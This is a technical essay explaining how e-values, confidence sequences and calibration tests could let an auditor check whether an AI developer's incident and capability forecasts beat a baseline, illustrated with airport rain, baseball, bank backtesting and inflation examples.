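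The t-test without interim looks generally had more power than the e-values, partly because Ville's inequality has to hold for every possible e-process. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, point out that the true chance of reaching 1/α is often much lower than α. They set a lower threshold by running the same e-process on many independent datasets where the null hypothesis is true. An auditor of AI developers can't do this, because there is only one history of AI incidents and nobody knows whether the always-null is true in it.

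The power comparison also makes the classical tests look better than they are if events are rare. The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual choice for comparing forecasters, divides the average score gap by an estimate of its variability, much as a t-test does, but allows for correlation between successive gaps. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that when few outcomes fall outside the forecast range of interval and quantile forecasts, the test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, whichever one is better. In 250-day comparisons of risk forecasts for seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results in favour of the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those in favour of the more cautious model.

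The same thing can happen with yes-or-no questions, even if the auditor looks only once. Suppose the developer's forecasts are close to 2%, the baseline's are 5%, and the baseline is right. There is a 36% chance that 20 questions pass without an event. If that happens, the developer scores better on every question by nearly the same small amount, so the estimated variability is tiny and the developer's lead is statistically significant. Betting on 2% each time would give an e-value of 1.36 after those 20 questions.

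### Rain at four airports

Henzi and Ziegel also applied e-values to real forecasts of whether it would rain at four European airports, one to five days ahead. The data ran from January 2007 to January 2017, with 3,406 observations for Brussels, 3,617 for Frankfurt, 2,256 for London Heathrow and 3,241 for Zurich. They used half of each airport's data to fit the forecasting methods and the other half to compare them.

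They compared a general-purpose statistical method, a specialised method designed for rainfall, and a simplified version of the specialised method that ignored how much the underlying weather simulations differed. For the Brier score, they bet on a weighted average of the two forecasts being compared, with 75% of the weight on the method they expected to be better. If that method forecast 10% and the other forecast 30%, they would bet on 15%. The results for one-day-ahead forecasts are below, with the p-value from a Diebold–Mariano test in brackets.

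| Null hypothesis | Brussels | Frankfurt | London | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General method at least as good as specialised | 0.00 (0.9998) | 0.00 (0.78) | 0.03 (0.81) | 0.003 (0.93) |
| Simplified method at least as good as general | >100 (<0.0001) | >100 (0.02) | 15.0 (0.13) | >100 (0.006) |
| Simplified method at least as good as specialised | >100 (0.07) | >100 (<0.0001) | 2.8 (0.37) | 61.7 (0.0003) |

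The two kinds of test mostly agree. For the comparison in the second row, an evaluator who accepted an e-value of 10 as sufficient evidence could have stopped after 9% of the data in Brussels (about 150 forecasts) and 27% in Frankfurt (about 490). In Zurich, the evaluator would have needed 85% of the data.

For forecasts five days ahead, the specialised method overtook the general one at Brussels and Zurich. The p-values were 0.0002 and below 0.0001, but the e-values were only 17.0 and 15.2, so an auditor with a threshold of 20 would not have rejected either null hypothesis.

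At Brussels, the specialised method produced an e-value above 100 against its simplified version, but the Diebold–Mariano test gave a non-significant p-value of 0.07. The two methods' average Brier scores differed by only 0.001. Henzi and Ziegel attribute the disagreement to the null hypotheses. The Diebold–Mariano null is that the simplified method is at least as good on average, while the e-value's null is that it is at least as good every time. An auditor could likewise get a large e-value for a developer whose average lead was negligible.

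Henzi and Ziegel also tested forecasts of rarer events, the heaviest 10% of rainfall at each airport. They used only days when at least one of the two versions of the specialised method gave such rain a probability of 50% or more. For one-day-ahead forecasts, about five years of daily data at each airport yielded 116 such days in Brussels, 79 in Frankfurt, 72 in London and 92 in Zurich. They tested the hypothesis that the simplified version was at least as good under all proper scores, and expected to reject it easily if the full version gave better warnings. The e-value was 3,703 in Brussels but 0.18 in Frankfurt, 0.45 in London and 0.05 in Zurich, and they call the evidence for the full version surprisingly weak.

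## Testing whether the developer is better on average

Rejecting the always-null shows only that the developer had a better expected score than the baseline on at least one question, and the developer could still be worse on average. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster whose expected score gap is +0.1 in every seventh round and −1 in all the others. Those seventh rounds make the always-null false, so a powerful test will reject it, although the forecaster's average gap is −0.84. The same could happen in an audit if the developer were slightly better than the baseline at predicting its own next risk rating and much worse at predicting everything else.

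The same problem appears in real rain forecasts for European airports. Henzi and Ziegel's e-values favoring the general method over the simplified one were above 100 in Brussels, Frankfurt and Zurich. When Choe and Ramdas tested the same one-day-ahead forecasts for average performance, they found the general method significantly better only in Brussels.

### The average-null

Write gᵢ for the score gap on question i, and E[gᵢ] for its expected value given everything known when the forecasts were locked. The average expected gap over the first t questions is

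Δₜ = (E[g₁] + … + E[gₜ]) / t.

The average-null is the hypothesis that Δₜ is zero or negative at every time t, meaning the developer has never been ahead on average. The always-null implies the average-null, but the Sunday forecaster satisfies only the average-null. Evidence against the average-null is therefore harder to get and more informative than evidence against the always-null.

Choe and Ramdas describe the comparison as a game. Each round has three steps:

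1. The developer and the baseline state their probabilities, d and b.
2. A player called Reality sets the true probability, π, and keeps it hidden.
3. The outcome y is drawn with probability π, and everyone sees it.

The forecasters can use past outcomes, each other's past forecasts and any private information. There is no restriction on how π is chosen, so the risk may jump or drift from one round to the next. The auditor takes no part in the game and sees only d, b and y. Without seeing π, the auditor can't compute Δₜ, but can compute the average of the actual gaps, which differs from Δₜ only by chance. The auditor therefore needs a test to determine how large a difference chance could plausibly produce.

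### An e-process for bounded scores

Choe and Ramdas's e-process is

Eₜ = exp(λ × (g₁ + … + gₜ) − ψ(λ) × Vₜ).

It has four ingredients:

- **λ** is the stake. It is positive, and the auditor fixes it before the first question.
- **Vₜ** measures how much the gaps vary. It is the sum of (gᵢ − γᵢ)², where γᵢ is a guess at the gap made before the outcome is known. Choe and Ramdas usually take the average gap so far, but γᵢ = 0 is also allowed.
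- **c** is a limit on how far a gap can be from its guess. With γᵢ = 0, it is the largest possible gap in either direction. The stake λ has to be less than 1/c.
- **ψ(λ)** is the price charged for each unit of variation, [−ln(1 − cλ) − cλ] / c². For small stakes this is roughly λ²/2.

The second term is necessary because a lucky run raises an exponential by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it. Without this term, the expected value of Eₜ would exceed 1 even if the two forecasters were equally good.

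The proof is short when γᵢ = 0. It starts from an inequality that holds for any x that is at least −c:

exp(λx − ψ(λ)x²) ≤ 1 + λx.

Substitute gᵢ for x and take expected values. The right-hand side becomes 1 + λE[gᵢ], which is never more than exp(λE[gᵢ]). Dividing by that exponential shows that

exp(λ(gᵢ − E[gᵢ]) − ψ(λ)gᵢ²)

has an expected value of at most 1, whatever happened before. The product of these factors over all the questions, Lₜ, is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, like the auditor's money in the previous section. It equals Eₜ × exp(−λtΔₜ). If the average-null is true, Δₜ is never positive, so the second factor is at least 1 and Eₜ can't exceed Lₜ. By Ville's inequality, Lₜ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and the same limit applies to Eₜ.

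The last step works only because λ is the same for every question. An auditor who could vary λ could stake nothing on weekdays and a lot on Sundays, and make money against a forecaster who is worse on average. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues suggest half the largest permitted stake as a default in *Sequential model confidence sets* (2026). Choe and Ramdas split the initial dollar across many values of λ and add up the results.

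In the earlier example, the baseline forecasts 30%, the developer forecasts 10%, and 10 events happen in 100 questions. The Brier gap is +0.08 without an event and −0.32 with one, so the gaps add up to 4.0 and their squares add up to 1.6. Setting c = 0.32 and using half the largest stake gives λ = 1.5625 and ψ(λ) = 1.886. The e-value is then exp(6.25 − 3.02) = 25.3, compared with 39.2 for the product e-value against the always-null.

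The e-value depends heavily on the limit c. A Brier gap can be as large as 1, but an auditor who used c = 1 would get an e-value of only 5.4 from the same outcomes, so it helps to agree on narrower limits in advance. For example, if neither side may forecast more than 10% on a set of harm questions, no Brier gap in that set can exceed 0.19.

### Reporting the size of the gap

An e-value doesn't show how large the developer's lead is. A confidence sequence does, and it comes from the same calculation. The process Lₜ has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. As long as it stays below 40, rearranging the formula gives a lower limit for Δₜ, and repeating the argument with the signs reversed gives an upper limit:

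average gap so far ± [ln 40 + ψ(λ)Vₜ] / (λt).

With probability at least 95%, these intervals contain the true Δₜ simultaneously at every time t, so the auditor can publish a new interval after each question. An interval lies entirely above zero exactly when the e-value against the average-null is above 40. The threshold is 40 rather than 20 because the auditor allows a 2.5% error rate at each end of the interval.

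Suppose the audit in the example continues. The second hundred questions also have 10 events, but the risk then rises, and the third hundred have 35.

| Questions so far | Events so far | Average gap | 95% interval for Δₜ | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.040 | −0.003 to 0.083 | 25.3 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.040 | 0.009 to 0.071 | 642 |
| 300 | 55 | 0.007 | −0.030 to 0.044 | 0.00003 |

After 200 questions the auditor could reject the average-null, and that rejection remains correct because it means only that the developer had been ahead on average at some point. The developer could therefore keep quoting the e-value of 642 indefinitely, even though the interval after 300 questions shows that the auditor can no longer tell who is ahead. So the auditor should publish the current interval with any e-value.

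Early leads can disappear. In Brussels, the general method's lead over the simplified one was significant by 2012, was no longer significant from late 2012 to late 2015, and became significant again in 2016. Choe and Ramdas also simulated 10,000 rounds in which the better forecaster changed several times. Their intervals contained the true average throughout, whereas an ordinary 95% interval, recomputed after each round, had far more than a 5% chance of missing it at some point.

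With a single λ, the intervals eventually stop narrowing. In the example, if events continued indefinitely at a rate of one in ten, the interval would never be narrower than ±0.019. Choe and Ramdas's mixture over many values of λ avoids this, and the auditor can tune it to give the narrowest interval at about the number of questions they expect to resolve.

### The logarithmic score

The proof requires a limit on the gaps. Under the logarithmic score, the gaps have a limit only if the auditor sets a floor on forecasts. With the earlier floor of 0.01%, the limit is 9.21. The floor has to apply to the forecasts themselves. If the score instead replaces a forecast of zero with 0.01%, the test remains valid but the score is no longer proper.

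The resulting test is slow because λ must stay below 0.11 when the limit is 9.21. Suppose the developer gives a harm a probability of 0.01% and the baseline gives it 1%. A question where the harm doesn't occur then adds 0.00995 to the sum, and even the largest allowed λ would multiply the e-value by about 1.001.

Choe and Ramdas's alternative is a normalised score proposed by Winkler, which divides a forecaster's advantage on a question by its advantage under the more favourable outcome. Suppose the baseline gives an event 5% and the developer gives it 2%. The baseline scores 0.916 more than the developer if the event happens and 0.031 less if it does not, so its normalised score is +1 or −0.034. Because this score never exceeds 1, the auditor can test whether the baseline is at least as good without a floor, provided nobody forecasts exactly 0 or 1. The score has no fixed lower limit, so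 to test whether the developer is at least as good, the auditor swaps the roles and divides by the developer's advantage under its more favourable outcome.

The normalisation changes the weight of each question, so a question on which the forecasts nearly agree can count as much as one on which they are far apart. The two tests also use different weights. For an audit of harms, I would accept this only if the auditor named the normalised score as the main one before the forecasts were locked. Choe and Ramdas also offer an interval that needs no limit on the gaps, but its 95% guarantee is approximate and relies on a large sample, so it is poorly suited to rare events.

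### Ten years of baseball

Choe and Ramdas applied their method to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They compared the Las Vegas betting odds with FiveThirtyEight's published probabilities and with some simple rules. A positive lead in this table means the odds had the better average Brier score.

| Compared with the betting odds | 95% interval for the odds' lead | E-value |
|---|---|---|
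| FiveThirtyEight | 0.0006 to 0.0027 | 2,979 |
| Adjusted season win percentages | 0.0060 to 0.0098 | over 10,000 |
| 50% for every game | 0.0071 to 0.0112 | over 10,000 |

The interval for FiveThirtyEight excluded zero from about game 10,000 onward, roughly four seasons in. The final e-value is enormous, but the lead is tiny, with the interval centered at about 0.0016. A forecaster who was off by 4 percentage points on every game would trail a perfect one by that much.

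An AI developer and a good baseline could easily be this close, and no audit will have 10,000 questions about AI incidents. If the developer gives a risk 2%, the baseline gives it 5%, and the developer is right, the expected gap is 0.0009, which is even smaller than the lead in baseball. The gaps on such questions also vary less, which makes a difference easier to detect, but an auditor should still expect many comparisons to remain open for a long time, and someone has to decide what happens in the meantime.

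### The burden of proof

Bank regulators have a similar problem. Banks forecast their own losses, and those forecasts help determine how much capital they must hold, so a bank may prefer to forecast low losses. One common forecast is value-at-risk, the daily loss that a bank expects to exceed on, for example, 1% of days. Regulators backtest the forecasts by comparing them with actual losses. The traditional null hypothesis is that the bank's model is correct, so the bank passes unless the test rejects it.

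*Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) proposes comparing the bank's model with a standard one instead. The paper simulates 250 trading days on which the average return changes daily, and only one of the two models has information about that change. When the bank had the informed model, the comparison of value-at-risk forecasts favoured it 88% of the time and was otherwise undecided. When the bank had the uninformed model, traditional tests still accepted it, because its forecasts were correct given the little information it had. The climatological forecaster described earlier could pass these tests for the same reason.

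The comparison can start from either of two null hypotheses. If the null is that the bank's model is at least as good as the standard, the regulator has to prove that it is worse. If the null is that the bank's model is at most as good, the bank has to prove that it is better. Fissler and colleagues test both and colour the results green, yellow and red. An AI auditor can do the same with the confidence sequence:

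| Verdict on the developer | Current 95% interval | Null hypothesis rejected | Banking zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | wholly above zero | The baseline is at least as good | Green |
| Refuted | wholly below zero | The developer is at least as good | Red |
| Undecided | contains zero | Neither | Yellow |

The chance that the auditor ever announces a wrong "verified" or "refuted" is at most 5%, however often they update the verdict. The burden of proof affects only the undecided cases. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, point out that if a bank passes whenever the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator can't control how often an inferior model is accepted. Requiring the bank to show that its model is better limits that error directly.

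The case for putting the burden of proof on AI developers is at least as strong. They know the most about their models, choose their own risk probabilities and benefit when those are low. But harms are rare, so the test could remain undecided for years even if a developer is better than the baseline. The baseline would then prevail by default, even though the forecasters usually proposed as baselines have badly underestimated AI progress.

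Nolde and Ziegel note that a regulator doesn't object when a bank overestimates its risk, since a bank may always hold more capital than it needs. The same asymmetry suggests that, on harm questions, people deciding on precautions should use the higher of the developer's and the baseline's probabilities while the verdict is undecided. Only a developer that wanted others to rely on a lower probability than the baseline's would then have to show that its forecasts are better on average. This rule would lead to some unnecessary precautions, and it doesn't suit capability questions where overestimates and underestimates are both harmful.

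The comparative tests in both papers use the Diebold–Mariano method, which relies on large samples and a single analysis planned in advance. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, introduced e-values to bank supervision for testing forecasts of expected shortfall, the average loss on a bank's worst days. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, give a simpler example in which a bank forecasts an average loss of z and a variance of at most r. If z is right, the actual loss x gives an e-value of (x − z)²/r against the claim about the variance. With z = 0 and r = 4, a loss of 6 gives an e-value of 9. The regulator combines the e-values day by day and can raise an alarm at any time.

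E-backtesting's null hypothesis is that the bank has not underestimated its risk, so the burden of proof is on the regulator. It also checks the bank's figure without comparing it with anyone else's. An auditor can copy its continuous monitoring, but needs to compare the developer's forecasts with a baseline forecaster's to show that the developer's are better.

### Undecided does not mean equal

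An undecided verdict, like a non-significant p-value, doesn't show that the two forecasters are equally good. Every verdict is undecided on the day an audit opens because no questions have resolved yet.

To show that the developer is roughly as good as the baseline, the auditor needs a tolerance margin, m. The null hypothesis is then that the developer is worse by at least m on average. The auditor can test this by adding m to every gap or by checking whether the interval lies above −m. After the first 100 questions in the example, the interval ran from −0.003 to 0.083. This did not verify that the developer was better, but an auditor who had fixed a margin of 0.01 in advance could have said that it was at most 0.01 worse. To call the two forecasters equivalent, the auditor would need the whole interval to lie between −m and m.

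Medical researchers call the one-sided version a non-inferiority trial. Fissler and colleagues cite European guidance warning that such trials are "not conservative in nature", because many flaws in a trial bias its results toward finding equivalence. In an audit, if the questions were so easy that everyone scored well, any developer would look non-inferior. A developer could also pass by copying the baseline.

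A margin that looks small may be far too large for rare events. Suppose the developer gives a harm a 2% probability, the baseline gives it 5%, and the baseline is right. The developer has understated the risk by a factor of 2.5, but its expected Brier gap is only −0.0009, which is within a margin of 0.001. The auditor should derive the margin from the largest understatement they are willing to tolerate, separately for harm and capability questions.

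### Comparing several developers

If ten developers are each tested against the baseline at a 5% error rate, the chance of wrongly verifying at least one could be as high as 50%. Comparing the developers with one another adds 45 more pairs. Arnold and colleagues deal with this by using a sequential model confidence set, which is a list of the forecasters that could still be the best. The list starts with every forecaster, and one is removed once there is enough evidence that another is better. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the method never removes a best forecaster.

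For each forecaster, the auditor computes one e-value per rival, against the hypothesis that the forecaster is at least as good as that rival, and averages them. To adjust for the number of forecasters, the auditor then averages the e-values within every group that includes the forecaster and takes the lowest average. Suppose developers A and B and the baseline have e-values of 50, 2 and 0.5. A's lowest average is 17.5, from the group of all three. The threshold for removal is 20, so A stays on the list even though its own e-value is above the threshold. If A's e-value rose to 90, its lowest average would be 30.8 and the auditor would remove it.

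Arnold and colleagues simulated 49 forecasters, one of them perfect, and ran the test at a 90% confidence level. After 1,000 rounds, an average of 8.4 forecasters remained, and the perfect one remained in all 1,000 simulations. An older method, designed to be used only once, left a shorter list, but when they applied it repeatedly, it kept the perfect forecaster only about 80% of the time. In another simulation, the best forecaster overall was slightly worse than some rivals on Sundays. Because no forecaster was best in every round, they tested average performance instead, and the list shrank a little more slowly, to 10 forecasters.

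The auditor also has to decide whether a removal is permanent. Arnold and colleagues offer a version based on confidence sequences that tracks which forecasters have been best on average so far and lets removed forecasters return. In their study of wind-gust forecasts, some methods dropped off the list early but became competitive again after the underlying weather model changed. This version suits AI developers better because they replace their models and staff, although it takes more computation.

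All of these comparisons require everyone to answer the same questions. The auditor can ask every developer about every company's models, but each developer will have private information about only its own models. Otherwise, the auditor can test each developer against the baseline on that developer's own questions and apply the same adjustment to the resulting e-values. That would show which developers beat the baseline, but it wouldn't rank them.

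## Testing calibration by itself

A developer might claim only that it is calibrated, without claiming to beat the baseline. Being calibrated means, for example, that about 5% of the events to which it gives a 5% probability happen. An auditor can test this claim without a baseline, but first has to establish which kind of calibration the developer means.

### Calibrated given what information?

Suppose a developer gives each of its models a 5% chance of causing a certain kind of incident within a year. Half of the models can browse the internet and have a true risk of 9%, while the other half can't and have a true risk of 1%. The average risk is 5%, so the developer's forecasts are calibrated given its own stated probability, a property statisticians call auto-calibration. But they aren't calibrated given all the available information, because anyone who knows which models can browse could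 make better forecasts.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, note that an evaluator can check auto-calibration without seeing the information the forecaster used, which suits an outside auditor. But auto-calibration is much weaker than calibration given all available information, which would give a developer the best possible expected score on every question. An auditor can't confirm that a developer has this stronger property, but can find evidence against it by looking for facts that were known at the time of the forecasts and that predict the developer's errors.

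Sequential tests usually examine calibration given earlier forecasts and outcomes. If one incident makes the next more likely and the developer keeps forecasting 5%, its forecasts may be right on average and still fail such a test.

### Betting against the developer's probability

The auditor picks a recalibrated probability q and bets on it against the developer's d. The e-value is

- q/d if the event happens,
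- (1 − q)/(1 − d) if it does not.

This e-value is the likelihood ratio from the earlier test of dominance under all proper scores, with the developer's probability d replacing the baseline's. If d is correct, the expected e-value is d × q/d + (1 − d) × (1 − q)/(1 − d) = 1. The auditor can bet in either direction, because a calibrated developer's probabilities are neither too low nor too high.

If a developer always says 5% about events that happen 10% of the time, an auditor who bets on 10% doubles their money each time an event happens and loses about 5% of it each time one doesn't. After 100 questions with 10 events, $1 has grown to about $7.90.

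In practice the auditor has to estimate the 10% from earlier outcomes. One simple rule is q = (1 + events so far) / (20 + questions so far), which starts at the developer's 5% and moves towards the observed frequency.

| Questions | Events | E-value, betting on 10% throughout | E-value, learning q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 20 | 62 | 9.5 |
| 300 | 30 | 491 | 61 |

At this rate of events, the auditor who has to learn q needs about 240 questions to reach an e-value of 20, compared with about 145 for the auditor who knows q. Few audits of AI incidents will have that many questions.

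A developer that fails this test may still have a better expected score than the baseline if the baseline's probabilities are further from the truth.

### The safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Most developers will state many different probabilities, not just 5%. In medicine, the standard calibration check is the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which sorts the forecasts into groups, usually ten of equal size, and compares the number of events in each group with the number expected from the forecasts. The result can depend heavily on the grouping. *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test* (Henzi, Puke and Dimitriadis, 2023) applies the test to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan in 2005. For a single prediction method, different reasonable groupings gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have chosen the grouping to get the desired answer.

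Their "safe" version uses the e-value above and needs no groups. It learns q by isotonic regression, which finds the recalibrated probabilities that best fit the earlier outcomes, on the one condition that a higher stated probability never gets a lower recalibrated one. For a new forecast, the tester fits the regression twice, once as if the event had happened and once as if it had not. If the two fits give the new forecast the values g₁ and g₀, then

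q = g₁ / (g₁ + 1 − g₀).

With g₁ = 12% and g₀ = 8%, for example, q is 11.5%.

The e-value depends on the order in which the tester processes the data. For data with no natural order, Henzi and colleagues average the e-value over different orders, since picking the most favourable one would be another use of hindsight. An auditor whose questions resolve one after another can use that order.

For independent observations from a single population, Henzi and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the test, which averages over every possible order, can detect essentially any miscalibration. The evidence grows in proportion to the number of questions n, while the evidence lost while learning q grows only a little faster than √n. The ideal version takes too much computation to use, and the version they could run had less power than the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test in simulations. They don't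 consider this a problem, because people often use the ordinary test on very large datasets, where critics complain that it rejects even acceptably calibrated models. But for an auditor with a hundred questions about AI, the difficulty is that the test may miss real miscalibration.

### Forecasts of amounts

The answer to some audit questions is a number, such as the next model's test score, so the developer forecasts a whole probability distribution. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, in *Sequentially Valid Tests for Forecast Calibration*, test such forecasts with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to a result at or below the actual one. If a developer forecasts a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 8 points, and the model scores 70%, the PIT is 0.89. A calibrated forecaster's PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.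 If the forecasts are too narrow, the PITs cluster at both ends; if they are too wide, in the middle; and if they are biased, towards one end.

To get an e-value, the auditor chooses a probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 and takes its height at the PIT. The average height of any density on this interval is 1, so the expected e-value is 1 if the PITs are evenly spread. Arnold and colleagues use a beta density fitted to the earlier PITs. An auditor who suspects that the developer is overconfident might start with the U-shaped beta density with both parameters equal to 0.5. A score of 76%, two standard deviations above the developer's mean, would then multiply the auditor's money by 2.1, and a score at the mean of 60% would multiply it by 0.64.

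Evenly spread PITs are a fairly weak requirement. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who averages the true distribution with a copy of it shifted up or down at random. This forecaster's PITs are perfectly even, although the forecaster never states the true distribution.

These tests use one forecast per outcome. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives a separate test for forecasters who revise their probabilities repeatedly before a single outcome.

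### Nine models of inflation

Arnold and colleagues warn that a test run once at the end of the year can miss a bias that reverses halfway through, because the two halves cancel out. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, found several cases of this kind. They ran nine forecasting models on past data for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and compared the e-values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks once whether all the PITs together are evenly spread. They treated an e-value of about 100 as a clear rejection. These are some of the results for forecasts one month ahead, from 470 months of US data and 175 months for the euro area:

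| Model | When the evidence built up | Highest e-value | Full-sample p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, simple autoregression | 1990s | 18,200 | 0.26 |
| US, Bayesian vector autoregression | 2008–09 financial crisis | 2 × 10²² | 0.38 |
| Euro area, no change from last month | Inflation surge after the pandemic | 1,210 | 0.66 |
| Euro area, Bayesian vector autoregression | Inflation surge after the pandemic | 10¹⁵ | 0.21 |
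| Euro area, dynamic factor model | From late 2022 | about 10⁷ | 0.82 |

The Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast inflation jointly with interest rates and other series, did worst. Their distributions were too narrow and didn't widen in time when conditions changed. The full-sample test rejected none of the five models in the table. Grob and colleagues conclude that the simple models were surprisingly well calibrated. That seems generous, because the e-values for two of them passed 1,000 in the US data.

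An e-value can fall while a model is still miscalibrated. The US version of the dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series in a few common factors, gave distributions that were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. The e-value fell in the second period because the test still used bets that they were too wide. Over the full sample, the PITs looked roughly even. Similarly, a developer that overstated its risks for two years and then understated them for two could look calibrated over all four.

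The full-sample test sometimes detected miscalibration that the e-values missed. This happened mostly at longer horizons, where forecasts overlap and the correction for that overlap weakens the e-values. For euro-area forecasts 12 months ahead from a rolling average of past inflation, the p-value was 0.01 but the e-value barely changed. That p-value is doubtful, though, because it comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which assumes independent outcomes.

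The strength of the evidence against a model was also a poor guide to its accuracy. The euro-area factor model tied for the best average score among the nine models one month ahead, with 0.17 on a proper score for whole distributions, where lower is better. A random forest scored 0.51, but the e-value against it peaked at around 100 and then was below 1 for most of the period.

### Betting on features

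An auditor who looks only at the stated probabilities can't catch the developer that says 5% for every model, whether or not the model can browse, because the overall frequency is 5% and there is nothing to bet on. But an auditor who knows which models can browse could bet on 9% for those and 1% for the rest. After 100 questions about each group, with nine events for the models that can browse and one for the rest, the e-value would be 47.

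Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, develop this idea for quantile forecasts, such as the level that sales should stay below 70% of the time. They prove that a test using less information keeps its error rate, but may have no power to detect errors that show up only with more information. They audited Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, on sales data from 1,115 shops. Near the middle of the distribution, tests that ignored the circumstances rarely rejected its forecasts, while tests that took account of promotions or Saturdays rejected them far more often.

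Their method adjusts the weight of its bet on each feature as outcomes arrive, so the weights also indicate where the forecaster goes wrong. Adding features can slow the test because it has more weights to estimate, so betting on only the most relevant feature can be faster. An auditor who isn't sure which features matter can split the starting dollar between several single-feature bets. For AI models, the candidates might include internet access, whether outsiders can download the model, and the baseline's own forecast.

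### Is the developer better calibrated than the baseline?

Dimitriadis and Puke come closest to a direct test of this. They split a forecaster's average score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, and is the same for every forecaster. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the forecasts would improve the score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant one. The timid forecaster described earlier, who gave 0.8 and 0.2 to events with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has a Brier score of 0.01 (miscalibration) − 0.16 (discrimination) + 0.25 (uncertainty) = 0.10.

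The two forecasters can differ in opposite directions on the first two parts. Dimitriadis and Puke compared forecasts of the 1% value-at-risk for US share futures from 2008 to 2022:

| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Average score | P-value for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using prices within each day | 0.270 | 1.831 | 4.018 | 0.003 |
| Losses over the past 250 trading days | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.114 | 0.321 |

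The first method scored better but failed the calibration test. The second passed, although it responded slowly to crises. Dimitriadis and Puke criticise bank regulation for relying on tests that would favour the second.

They also provide p-values for the hypotheses that two forecasters are equally miscalibrated or discriminate equally well. They applied these to 154 quarters of US inflation forecasts by professional forecasters and by ordinary consumers. Neither the overall scores (p = 0.284) nor the miscalibration differed significantly, but the professionals discriminated significantly better (p = 0.037). An auditor could use the same test to compare a developer with a baseline, but it requires stricter conditions than an e-value test. Under the standard theory, the sample must be large and the statistical behaviour of the forecasts and outcomes must stay the same over time. The auditor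 also has to choose the sample size in advance and recalibrate with a straight line, or add terms where a line fits badly.

An anytime-valid version is hard to build because of the way calibration error depends on the outcomes. The Brier gap on one question is

(b − y)² − (d − y)² = b² − d² − 2y(b − d).

The squares of y cancel, which leaves a straight line in y. The expected gap is therefore the same line with the true probability in place of y, and every question provides evidence on its own. Calibration error does not break down into a gap for each question that an auditor could bet on and accumulate. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) defines it by grouping the questions that received the same forecast x, taking the distance |ȳ − x| between the frequency of events and the forecast, and averaging over the groups. A single question forecast at 50% always has an error of 0.5, even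 if 50% is exactly right, while two such questions have an error of zero if exactly one of the two events happens.

The auditor also can't tell which forecaster is better by running a calibration test on each and comparing the e-values. Suppose the true probability is 10%, the developer says 5% and the baseline says 16%. After 200 questions with 20 events, an auditor betting on 10% has an e-value of 62 against the developer and 20 against the baseline, although the baseline is further from the truth in percentage points. The e-values also depend on how well the auditor bets. An auditor who had to learn q from the outcomes would have an e-value of 9.5 against the developer instead of 62. Even if one forecaster fails and the other passes, the difference between them may be due to chance.

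Other work doesn't appear to fill this gap. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) tests whether one forecaster is calibrated given another's forecasts, but in one version of the test, choosing different grid points could completely change the p-value for the same dataset. Antonov and colleagues leave head-to-head comparison to future work.

The auditor can use the earlier tests of average performance in one case, where each forecaster gives a constant probability across a set of questions. If the developer always says 5% and the baseline always says 10%, neither discriminates between the questions, so the average expected Brier gap equals the difference in miscalibration. The auditor could collect such questions under a rule fixed in advance and test them together. This compares the two forecasters' calibration given both stated probabilities, which is stricter than comparing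 each one's auto-calibration. Few pairs of probabilities will recur often enough for this test.

### Passing without any knowledge

A forecaster can always make its calibration score arbitrarily small. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that this takes no knowledge of the events, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes to make the forecaster fail. In each round, the forecaster picks a probability and the adversary picks the outcome, with neither seeing the other's choice. The forecaster has to randomise, because an adversary who could predict the forecasts would make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 points.

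A small amount of randomness is enough. Suppose the forecaster uses whole percentages, and past questions given 40% had three more events than the forecasts implied, while those given 41% had one fewer. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/4 and 41% with probability 3/4. If the event happens, it will worsen the record at 40% or improve the record at 41%, depending on which forecast was given. If it doesn't happen, these effects are reversed. The weights make the effects almost cancel on average, whatever the adversary does. The forecaster can always find two neighbouring values like these, or one value with no error so far, because questions given 0% can't have too few events and questions given 100% can't have too many.

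In Foster and Vohra's result, the total calibration error after T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound on the average error falls about tenfold when the number of rounds rises a thousandfold. According to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026), the first improvement to the exponent took more than two decades.

Sandroni extended the problem to other tests in 2003. If a test has a fixed number of rounds, uses only the forecasts and outcomes, and would pass someone stating the true probabilities 95% of the time, then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the events can also pass it 95% of the time by randomising their forecasts, whatever the outcomes are. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) concludes that tests of this kind essentially cannot reject a strategic expert.

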